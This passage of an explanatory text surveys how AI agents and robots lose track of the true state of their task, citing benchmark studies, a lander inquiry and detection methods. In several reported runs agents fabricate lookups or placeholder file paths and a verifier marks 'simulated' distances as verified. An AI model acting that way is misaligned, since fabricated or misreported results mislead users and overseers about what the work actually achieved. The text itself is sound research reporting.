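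The false entry in this agent's estimate was that it had asked Alex Turner. Given that entry, waiting was sensible, at least for a while. Two observations in the log were evidence of the mistake, but the agent reacted to neither.

### How false entries get in

Sometimes an agent misreads correct information. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Backlund and Petersson, the agent runs a simulated vending business. The decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model had runs that derailed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

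A failed action can also look like a successful one. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark of web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. In one example, an agent's invalid command fails silently. The agent assumes it worked and continues with other commands that depend on it, much as Gemini CLI did with its missing folder.

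An agent's information can also go out of date. Suppose an agent reads a database's schema (the description of its tables and columns) and someone then renames a column. The agent keeps writing queries that use the old name. Its record was accurate at the time, so checking where the record came from would not reveal the problem. At best, the next query fails with an error. Otherwise it may return wrong results that look normal.

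Omissions are harder to spot because there is no false sentence to find. In another HORIZON example, an agent builds an intermediate table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis reuses the table, so the totals are too high even if each later query is correct. Omissions can also occur when a run outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and the harness cuts or condenses older messages. This can remove a notice about who owns a file, for example.

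Finally, the agent may make something up. It may report a lookup it never performed, or give a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file path. In some of the runs Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the tool then reported success, so what the agent had made up looked correct in the log.

### Tracing errors through 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to see how such errors lead to failure. Of these runs, 88 came from a public collection named Who&When and involved teams of agents trying to answer questions that required several steps of research. For each run, the researchers identified an origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

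The most common origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information (40 runs), followed by fabrication (25) and observations that an agent misread or dropped (10). In the other 20 runs, the origin was a faulty tool, a defective task description, a garbled handoff between agents or a similar problem.

In the Who&When runs, failures originated a median of 18% of the way through and became visible a median of two-thirds of the run later. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the deciding steps come early in coding agents' runs. But many of the Who&When runs are short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger part of the sample and 33 in the smaller, so an early origin can be as soon as the second message.

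In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept a wrong picture of the state and reused it. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it in a message to another, which then acted on it. The median time to failure was 5 steps after a fabricated fact and 8.5 steps after a misread observation, but only ten runs involved misread observations, so the difference may be chance.

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 60 (88%), agents had the evidence and did not use it. In 41 of these, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on regardless. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

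An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, and they ended up in a different form of the same loop.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they aren't rates for agents in general. The sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. This selection also nearly guarantees the finding that no response removed the wrong state, because an error the agent had completely removed could hardly have caused the final failure.

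Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the logs. A separate instance read each complete log and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol. No human annotated the same fields for comparison, but the researchers made two checks that didn't depend on Claude.

The first check used Who&When's human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The origin Claude identified was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. It was later in 11 runs, mostly because the agents had repaired the error that the human marked and a different one caused the failure. The comparison supports the rough location of the origins but doesn't test Claude's judgments about which evidence the agents ignored.

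For the other check, a program searched all 184 raw Who&When logs for crashes. In 26 of the 58 runs by the Magentic-One system, a content filter at the model provider had stopped the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An agent's wrong belief about the environment can explain these failures only in part, if at all.

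Claude also judged whether restoring the agents' own state to just before the origin would have helped, and considered it sufficient in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test this.

### When past mistakes cause new ones

When one error follows another in a log, the first may have made the second more likely, or a difficult task may have caused both. The log alone is not enough to tell which happened. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by inserting errors into the history.

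The task is deliberately trivial. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total, which is the only state it has to track. If the total is 40 and the word's number is −15, the right answer is 25. The sequence of words serves as the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

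Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the error rate per turn was rising. Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it caused the decline.

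To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy must come from length. Smaller models did lose accuracy in this case, while three much larger ones, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the large models.

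Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely, follows from how language models learn. Models are trained largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a list of wrong sums, that may be another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake in a run, because the history contains no mistakes until then. The chance of a perfect run is therefore the same with or without it. Self-conditioning only changes how the agent performs after the first mistake, which matters most in tasks where recovery is possible.

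Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model errs on 1% of turns when its history is clean, and that its error rate rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of earlier turns that contain errors. By turn 100, its average error rate is about 2% and stays near there. If the rise is 0.9 points instead, the rate at turn 100 is nearly 5% and still climbing slowly toward 10%. If the rise is a full point, the rate keeps climbing toward 100%.

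The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, training that rewards success at a task may weaken a model's tendency to simply continue the text it is given. Second, the setup removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

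If the fresh start is what helps, the result may not apply to every agent. In this task the context contains the dictionary and every word so far, so a model can ignore its last total and work out the right one from the beginning. An agent that misread a web page forty steps ago can correct the mistake only if the page is still in its context or it opens the page again.

The models date from 2025, and the test with inserted errors covered only one family of thinking models. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that had to answer directly managed no more than six. This is strong evidence that thinking helps with long calculations, but the test had only one turn, so the models had no earlier answers to condition on.

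Hiding old mistakes helps as well. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, the models lasted longer, and the fewer turns they kept the better. This works because the model needs nothing from before its last running total, but real tasks rarely allow so much history to be dropped. Asking the model to recheck its total at every turn helped less. Gemma 3 improved at first but then did worse, because the extra text filled its context sooner. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the recheck.

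The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. But an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as having no better idea, and these logs don't show which explanation is right.

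### Comparing the estimate with the true state

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, attempted a similar comparison in areas that are harder to grade than a running total: customer service, household tasks, research questions and puzzles. At each step, one fixed procedure infers a state from the agent's log, and another builds the true state from the benchmark's records. Each state description has up to seven parts, such as progress on the task, beliefs about the environment and the next planned step.

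If d_k is the distance between the implied and true versions of part k, and ω_k is the weight of that part, the error e and the fidelity F are

e = √(Σ_k ω_k d_k²)

F = 1 − e

The weights add up to one, so in a state with two equally weighted parts, each has a weight of 0.5. If the agent is exactly right about one part and off by 0.6 on the other, the error is √(0.5 × 0.36) ≈ 0.42 and the fidelity is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

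Song and Cai then compare the fidelity F with the validity L of the current action, which is 1 if the action is valid at that point and 0 if it isn't. They call L − F the local–global gap. A large gap means the agent is taking valid actions while its overall picture is wrong. The gap was 0.62 to 0.68 in simulated airline customer service. On GAIA, it reached 0.857 at steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions, so average fidelity there was at most about 0.14, since L is never more than 1.

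The GAIA figure is harder to interpret than the airline result. A research question has no simulated world behind it, so the true state comes from the benchmark's answer, and an agent that has gathered half the evidence might score low without believing anything false. Both results suggest that an agent can lose track of the task and still pass a check that only tests whether each action is valid.

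Errors also came in clusters. In simulated retail customer service, Song and Cai found that agents had more long bursts of errors than predicted by a model with the same average error rate but independent errors. A two-state model, in which an agent that is wrong tends to stay wrong, came closer.

Errors cluster in the earlier example, where a lost agent has a 10% chance of recovering at each step. It stays lost for ten steps on average, whereas independent errors with the same overall frequency would come in runs averaging only 1.1 steps. Clusters don't prove that one error causes the next, however, because a hard stretch of the task would also produce them.

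In a controlled puzzle, a disturbance had a much larger effect when facts depended on other facts. The average divergence between paired runs was 0.12 on the study's scale with one layer of facts and about 1.9 with two to eight layers. In every case, the divergence levelled off within about 7 to 12 steps.

In ALFWorld, agents readily left both wrong and successful belief states. Song and Cai estimate the probability of leaving at 0.97 for a wrong state and 0.82 for a successful one. If these were the only two states and the probabilities applied at every step, an agent would still spend about 46% of its time in the wrong one.

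This looks very different from the 95 failed runs, where false beliefs persisted to the end, partly because those runs include only failures. The environments may also matter. In a simulated house, an agent that wrongly believes a drawer contains a mug finds out when it opens the drawer. An agent that has misread a web page may take many more steps without encountering anything that depends on the page's actual content.

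Song and Cai don't name the model they used, and a different procedure for extracting the implied state could give different numbers. They acknowledge that simple persistence explains part of the clustering and that they found no sharply defined critical regime, although their subtitle refers to "self-organized criticality", the theory that some systems drift by themselves to a point where small disturbances can set off very large ones. Early signs of trouble in the retail tasks only weakly predicted later failure. Given one run that would fail and one that wouldn't, ranking them by these signs gave the correct order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difficulty of the task predicted failure about as well.

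### Lost, unseen or unused information

More memory helps an agent that loses track only if the agent has lost information it once had. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. A long-horizon task needs many steps, a long-context model can attend to a lot of text at once, and a system with long-term memory keeps information from one step or session to the next. A harness can get a model with a short context through a long task by summarising as it goes, and a model with an enormous context window may still start each session with no record of the last one.

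For any particular wrong belief, it helps to ask where the information that would have corrected it was at the time.

| Correcting information | Example | Would a larger context help? |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the agent | A resource became unavailable and no message reported it | No |
| Reached the agent but dropped out of the context | The harness cut an early notice about who owns a file | Yes |
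| Was in the context but unused | The user said never to touch the payments tables, and a later clean-up step proposes deleting one of their indexes | No |

Wang, Bai and colleagues count the last two rows separately in HORIZON, as "memory limitation" and "catastrophic forgetting". (Machine-learning researchers usually use the second term for a model's loss of old skills when it trains on new ones.) Together with false assumptions, these categories made up 27.5% of the failures. The other 72.5% were errors in planning, in following instructions and in dealing with the environment, and errors that built on earlier mistakes. Lost context caused only a minority of failures, but the researchers report that memory-related failures become more prominent as tasks get longer.

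A language model also assigned these categories. On 40 runs, its agreement with a human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts had a kappa of only 0.61 with each other, which suggests that the boundaries between categories are partly a matter of judgement.

In the study of 95 failed runs, agents had contrary evidence in their input but failed to act on it in 60. Most of those runs were too short to put much strain on a context window, so the study provides little evidence about how often agents lose information in long runs. Some of Zhong and colleagues' incident reports do involve such losses. The running-sum experiment most clearly separates losing information from failing to use it. Much larger models nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy from a long history, but they remained vulnerable to errors in it.

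*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, a January 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, focuses on information that never reached the agent. Its author ran a small model, Gemma 2B, on two simple text tasks and measured drift at each step as the share of true facts that were missing or wrong in the agent's notes. An agent with room for more notes drifted almost exactly as much as one with less room.

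That result is unsurprising, because the preprint traces the drift to changes that the agent did not observe, and keeping more old observations doesn't reveal them. In one task, for example, a resource could become unavailable regardless of what the agent did.

The experiment can't establish the preprint's larger claim, that natural language is a structurally unsound way to hold a state, because it includes no agent that holds the state in another form. The corridor robot's filter would also miss a change that none of its sensors registered, though its uncertainty would at least grow between readings. The claim that the agent's reasoning stayed coherent as it drifted is also weak, because the study measured coherence by the length of the reasoning.

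### Errors that accumulate in a document

Errors can build up even if the agent remembers nothing between steps, as long as each step changes a file and the next step starts from the result. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 fields and includes Python code, accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music.

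The model gets a document and an instruction, such as to split a ledger into one file per expense category. A new session, with no memory of the first, then gets the result and the opposite instruction, to merge the files back into one, ordered by date. If both edits are perfect, the result matches the original document. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

A program then extracts the content of the final document and compares it with the original. A recipe loses no points if the ingredients come in a different order or if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but it loses many if 200 g becomes 800 g. A model could score 100% by leaving the document alone, so Laban and colleagues also checked that models attempted the edits.

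They tested 19 models. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for five of them. The last column, calculated from the second, shows what would remain if each of the ten round trips preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
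| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

All five models did better than the constant rate predicts, so the damage slows over time. One likely reason is that fragile documents lose much of their content early and the sturdier ones then keep the average from falling as fast, a mixture effect like the one in the hazard-rate dispute.

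A short test would have been a poor guide to how the models perform over more interactions. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after 2 interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20.

Every session starts fresh, so the models can't have been conditioning on a record of their own earlier answers, and the context didn't grow with each interaction. Once a session has dropped an entry from the ledger, the next session receives a ledger that looks complete and has no earlier copy to compare it with. That session may have no evidence of the error, whereas the agents in the 95 failed runs usually had contrary evidence they could have used.

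The losses varied greatly by field. In Python, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content over 20 interactions. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The tools that Laban and colleagues tried didn't help. When four of the models could read files, write files and run code, they scored 6 points lower on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The models tended to rewrite files instead of editing them with code, even though a program that changes only the intended lines should leave the rest of a document intact. They also had to process two to five times as much input text.

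Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that strong current models lost roughly 19 to 34% of a document's content over 20 interactions, which matches the range for the five best models in the paper it discusses. The average loss for Python was below 1%. These percentages don't measure whether the model completed the task, whether a user would be satisfied with the result, or how capable the model is in general.

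Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, with little human checking between steps and a much simpler set of tools than a commercial product would have. The researchers say production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, orchestration and specialised tools, but they give no measurements of how much.

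## Detecting a wrong state estimate

To check its state estimate, an agent has to predict what it should observe if the estimate is right, then compare that prediction with what it actually observes. The difference is called the residual. The agent needs this indirect check because it has no copy of the true state, whereas Laban and colleagues could measure the damage to a document by comparing it with the original they had kept.

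### The residual test

Some disagreement is normal. When the corridor robot reaches the marker at step 25, its own estimate has a variance of 0.25 m² and the marker reading has a variance of 0.04 m², so the residual has an expected variance of 0.29 m². The test squares the residual and divides by that figure:

score = residual² / expected variance

If the filter's error figures are right, the score averages 1. If the errors are also normally distributed, 99% of scores fall below 6.63, so 6.63 is a common threshold. With this threshold, the software flags disagreements larger than about 1.39 m. For example, a disagreement of 1 m scores 3.4, and one of 2 m scores 13.8.

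Dividing by the expected variance matters because a disagreement that is ordinary at one step may be alarming at another. At step 4 the robot's estimate is much tighter and the expected variance is only 0.08 m², so a 1 m disagreement scores 12.5.

It also makes the test depend on the filter's own figures. Suppose the designer set the error per step to 3 cm when it is actually 10 cm. By step 25 the filter gives a standard deviation of 0.15 m instead of 0.5 m, and the expected variance is 0.15² + 0.04 = 0.0625 m². The 1 m disagreement now scores 16. Many systems discard flagged readings to guard against faulty sensors, and this one would discard the reading that could have corrected its estimate.

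The filter can repeat this mistake for many steps. If there is a marker every 25 steps and the robot stays 1 m off, the scores at steps 50, 75 and 100 are 11.8, 9.3 and 7.7, and the filter discards those readings too. It first accepts a marker at step 125, when its understated variance has grown enough to lower the score to 6.6. A filter with the right figures would have moved its estimate by 0.86 m at the first marker.

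A high score shows that the estimate and the reading disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The wheels may have slipped, or someone may have moved the marker. Several high scores in a row make a passing glitch unlikely and suggest a lasting fault in the sensor or the estimate. A designer can also average the score over many runs. For the overconfident filter, the average would be about 4.6 at the first marker instead of 1, which would reveal the wrong figure before it did any harm.

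### Cumulative tests for slow bias

The residual test is poor at detecting small errors that are always in the same direction. The robot with worn wheels, for example, falls 2 cm short at every step. If it corrects its position at a marker every 25 steps, the bias shifts each residual by about one standard deviation. Each reading has roughly a 6% chance of crossing the 99% threshold, so the robot would pass 17 markers on average before the test flagged anything.

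A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one reading to the next. Let z be the residual divided by its expected standard deviation, with its sign kept. After each reading t, the software updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The CUSUM test raises an alarm when the running total C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the designer wants to detect, so here k = 0.5, and a typical limit is h = 4. When the robot is working properly, z averages zero, and subtracting the allowance at each marker brings the total back toward zero. The total can't go below zero, so a long period without faults doesn't delay detection of a later one. With worn wheels, z averages 1, so the total rises by about 0.5 per marker and reaches the limit after about eight markers.

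That is about half the wait, and false alarms are also less frequent. Two such totals, one for each direction, raise a false alarm about once in 170 readings, compared with once in 100 for the single-reading test. But CUSUM is slower to detect sudden faults. A single disagreement of 2 m, which the residual test catches at once, adds only about 3 to the total, so designers often run both tests.

Neither test can detect an error that the estimate and the reading share. If someone had positioned the markers by driving the same worn robot down the corridor and trusting its step count, the marker positions would contain the same error as the robot's estimate, and the residuals would be near zero.

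### Two landings

Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016, tracked its orientation by adding up the turning rates from an onboard measurement unit. *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of the inquiry's report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the lander's crash to the moment the parachute opened. The lander swung faster than the unit could measure, and the unit raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at that limit, although it was swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down.

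The project's engineers had believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. It lasted longer, and nobody had tested it after delivery. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

Nearly a minute after the parachute opened, the radar came on and gave accurate distances to the ground. To turn a distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The estimated angle was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of about −0.97, so the software calculated an altitude far below the surface of Mars.

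The software compared the radar's readings with those from the measurement unit, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such failure would come from the radar, but also that the lander couldn't land without it. After a time limit, the software therefore used the radar data anyway, and combining it with the wrong orientation gave a large negative altitude. The software then released the parachute and fired the thrusters. The rule for switching them off used an energy value calculated from altitude and speed, and the negative altitude satisfied it immediately. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) states that the thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

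The software detected the disagreement but had no way to locate the error. Tolker-Nielsen lists simple checks that would have helped, such as checking that the altitude isn't negative and hasn't dropped from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The radar echoes were also evidence against the estimated orientation, because an upside-down lander would not have received them from the ground. The inquiry board thought a landing might still have been possible at that stage, since the radar could also have helped to work out which way was up.

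In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, because the software rejected an altitude reading. ispace (2023) reports that the lander passed over a crater rim about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply as the ground fell away. The gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the designers had allowed for, so the software treated the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, a newsletter on lunar exploration, notes that the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

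According to the lander's estimate, the rest of the descent went to plan. It slowed to less than 1 m/s, upright, at an estimated altitude of zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel and then, ispace believes, fell to the surface. The company had changed the landing site after its main design review in February 2021, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach. In terms of the residual test, the limit on disagreement was too tight for that terrain. The rejection was also permanent, whereas the overconfident corridor robot eventually accepts a marker.

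The sensor that measured distance to the ground was right in both cases. Always trusting that sensor would have helped Hakuto-R. Schiaparelli's software in effect did so, but the lander still crashed because the software calculated altitude from both the correct distance and a wrong orientation. To settle the disagreement, Schiaparelli's software also needed the information that a lander in flight cannot be below ground, and Hakuto-R's needed the information that there was a 3 km cliff on its route.

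### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

A robot that has learned to fold towels from demonstrations usually has no explicit state estimate or expected variance, so the residual test can't be used. Researchers instead train a separate detector that scores the run at each moment, using camera images, planned actions or the robot policy's internal signals. A high score means the run differs from successful runs or resembles failed ones.

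A method called conformal prediction sets the detector's threshold from recorded successful runs. In a simple version, the engineer first averages the score at each moment over some successful runs. She then takes 99 more successful runs and records the most that each one's score rises above that average. To have at most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, she uses the 95th smallest of those 99 values as the margin, and the alarm goes off when a score exceeds the average by more than that. A new successful run's largest rise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time.

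The 5% guarantee applies to the whole run rather than to each step, which is an advantage in long tasks. It holds even if the scores are not normally distributed, but only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. They compared several ways of computing its score on simulated tasks and on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs the detector flags and the share of successful runs it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 50%. With the best-performing score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the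 real robots, so a user who has to choose a score in advance should expect somewhat less.

The alarms tended to come before a successful run would have finished. That leaves some time to stop the robot, but not necessarily to prevent the failure, since in the examples Xu and colleagues show, the score jumps as the gripper loses the part or a fold fails. Their formula for detection time also averages over test runs without separating out the failed ones, so early false alarms would make a detector look faster. *FailureSpot* (2026) examines timing in more detail. It measures the detector's accuracy at each moment of a run and compares this with how early the detector first raises a flag in failed runs.

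Changed conditions hurt detection most. When the towel started out crumpled or had an unfamiliar colour, most of the score methods did worse with thresholds set under the usual conditions, and at times they flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successes from the new setting helps, but requires collecting those successes first. Xu and colleagues add that the robots' successes in these settings were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

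*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and are meant to handle many tasks. A small network estimates from the model's internal activity whether the run is failing. One version adds up the network's outputs over time, much like a CUSUM without the allowance. The network is trained on both successful and failed runs, each labeled only with its outcome.

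On simulated tasks that the detector had not seen in training, this version achieved an average ROC-AUC of 78%. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would again give 50%. The best alternative reached about 74%. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens reached only 54 to 62%, which suggests that token probabilities are not a reliable way to detect errors on their own.

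*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach under harder conditions, with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. It measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On a real robot running a model called π0, the *SAFE* detector scored 0.41, while a detector that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73. With a related model, π0-FAST, the scores were 0.75 and 0.77. Always predicting failure scores this high because more than half of the runs failed.

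To fix this, they added deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data. F1 rose to 0.54 and 0.81, which beats the constant alarm on π0-FAST but not on π0. These figures are averages over nine thresholds, some of which rarely trigger an alarm, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. But choosing one well requires data from the conditions in which the robot will work. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, but their calculation gives the constant alarm zero instead of 50%, so their values are not comparable with the 78% above.

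### Checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent has no expected variance either, but much of its environment is digital, so the harness can use ordinary code to check many things exactly, such as whether a folder exists.

The simplest check is read-after-write, in which the agent makes a change, such as creating a folder, and then reads back what should have changed. The folder example used invented numbers, with mkdir working 98% of the time and a listing being right 99% of the time. With those numbers, a listing that shows the new folder cuts the chance that the folder is missing from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 5,000. The agent has to look in the right place, which Gemini CLI did not do when it listed the source folder.

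The agent should also read from the actual environment, not a cached copy. Some databases take a moment to pass a change on to all their copies, so a read just after a successful write can return the old value. An agent that mistakes the old value for a failed write and repeats the write may place an order twice.

A postcondition is a statement that must be true once an action is complete, preferably written down beforehand. For moving 40 files, "the source is empty" is a weak postcondition, because deleting the files would satisfy it too. "The destination exists and contains 40 files with the same names and sizes" is much stronger. Postconditions can also catch losses that an agent could never notice in a later session. If an agent splits a ledger by category, the number of entries and the total amount across the new files should match the original, and a program can check this while the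 original still exists.

An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout the task. For example, an altitude is never negative, and an agent with permission to edit one project should never change a file outside it. Invariants are useful when nobody can predict the particular mistake. Schiaparelli's designers could have written a rule against negative altitudes without foreseeing the 165-degree error.

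Facts in an agent's notes can go out of date, so they also need an expiry date. If a fact has a 1% chance of changing at each step, the chance that it still holds drops to about 95% after five steps. At 0.1% per step, the same drop takes 51 steps. A database schema can therefore stay in the notes longer than a stock level that other people keep changing. Expiry dates make old information count for less, much as the growing variance does for the corridor robot between markers. Before deleting something permanently, the agent should read the current state again, even if the expiry date has not passed.

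These checks cover only what someone thought to specify. In the HORIZON example where an agent forgot to exclude deleted records, a check that the table exists and has rows would pass. A check can also fail for the same reason the agent did. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" might have looked up the recipient by display name and found its own account. A permanent account number would have distinguished the two accounts.

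If a failed check only appears as another line in the context, the agent may ignore it, as agents ignored contrary evidence in most of the 95 failed runs. The harness can instead block the next command until the check passes.

### What a model can find in its own work

When a check is hard to write as code, a developer may ask the model to check itself. This involves three separate abilities: detection (recognising that there is an error), localisation (finding the step where it occurred) and correction (producing the right result).

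*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, all well behind current models, on 500 of the harder problems in a set of school mathematics questions. For each wrong solution, the model had to judge whether it was correct. Separately, the model had to check and correct the solution, once without help and once with a hint about where the error was, taken from its own attempt to locate the error.

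| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but repaired few of them. Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it recognised, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model found no error in its first attempt. Hints roughly halved the success rate of both models. DeepSeek went from 5 corrections to 8 with hints, contrary to Li's conclusion that hints hurt all the models, but with only 30 errors that difference may be chance. Since the models produced the hints, one explanation for the lower success rates is that the hints pointed to the wrong step and drew attention away from the real mistake. This is a guess, because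 there is no score for how well the models located their errors.

The detection column is also less informative than it looks, because Li calculated it from wrong solutions only. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Without the share of correct solutions that each model rejected, we can't tell whether a model that scored 82% can distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones or just calls most solutions wrong. The correction columns also don't count correct answers that a model would have made wrong by revising them.

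Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the question, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. The evidence is weak because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek's results come from only 30 cases. If Li is right, agents built on better models would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be those that self-checking misses.

Newer reasoning models handle at least one kind of error much better. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert a mistake, such as 15 in place of 1.5, and then let the first model continue without telling it that anything was wrong. On the full set of school problems, the inserted mistake reduced accuracy from 88% to 11% for Command R7B, a small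 model, from 96% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, and only from 96% to 89% for DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to reason at length.

A correct final answer here shows that the model detected, located and repaired the error, or found a way around it, without a separate checking stage. But the original problem was still in the model's context, so it could compare the altered number with the text. As with the running totals, the model can't make that comparison once the source has left the context. Silver and colleagues also warn that their inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes naturally.

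In tests by Silver and colleagues, QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, got 66% right when the altered beginning was its own but 24% when it came from another model. They found that QwQ started its usual self-questioning only when the earlier text was in a familiar style. R1 showed almost no such difference. An agent's context is full of tool output and other agents' messages, so developers should test self-checking on such text as well as on the model's own solutions.

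Even a good self-check relies on evidence already in the context. A folder listing or test run adds new evidence, so it is usually the better first choice when available. A separate model can also serve as a judge, but this has its own weaknesses.

### The cost of false alarms

A check with a 1% false alarm rate sounds strict, but an agent that runs it at every step of a 200-step task gives it 200 chances to go off. If the false alarms are independent, the share of sound runs with at least one is

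1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%, with two alarms per run on average. If alarms come in clusters, fewer runs will have one, but those runs will have more of them.

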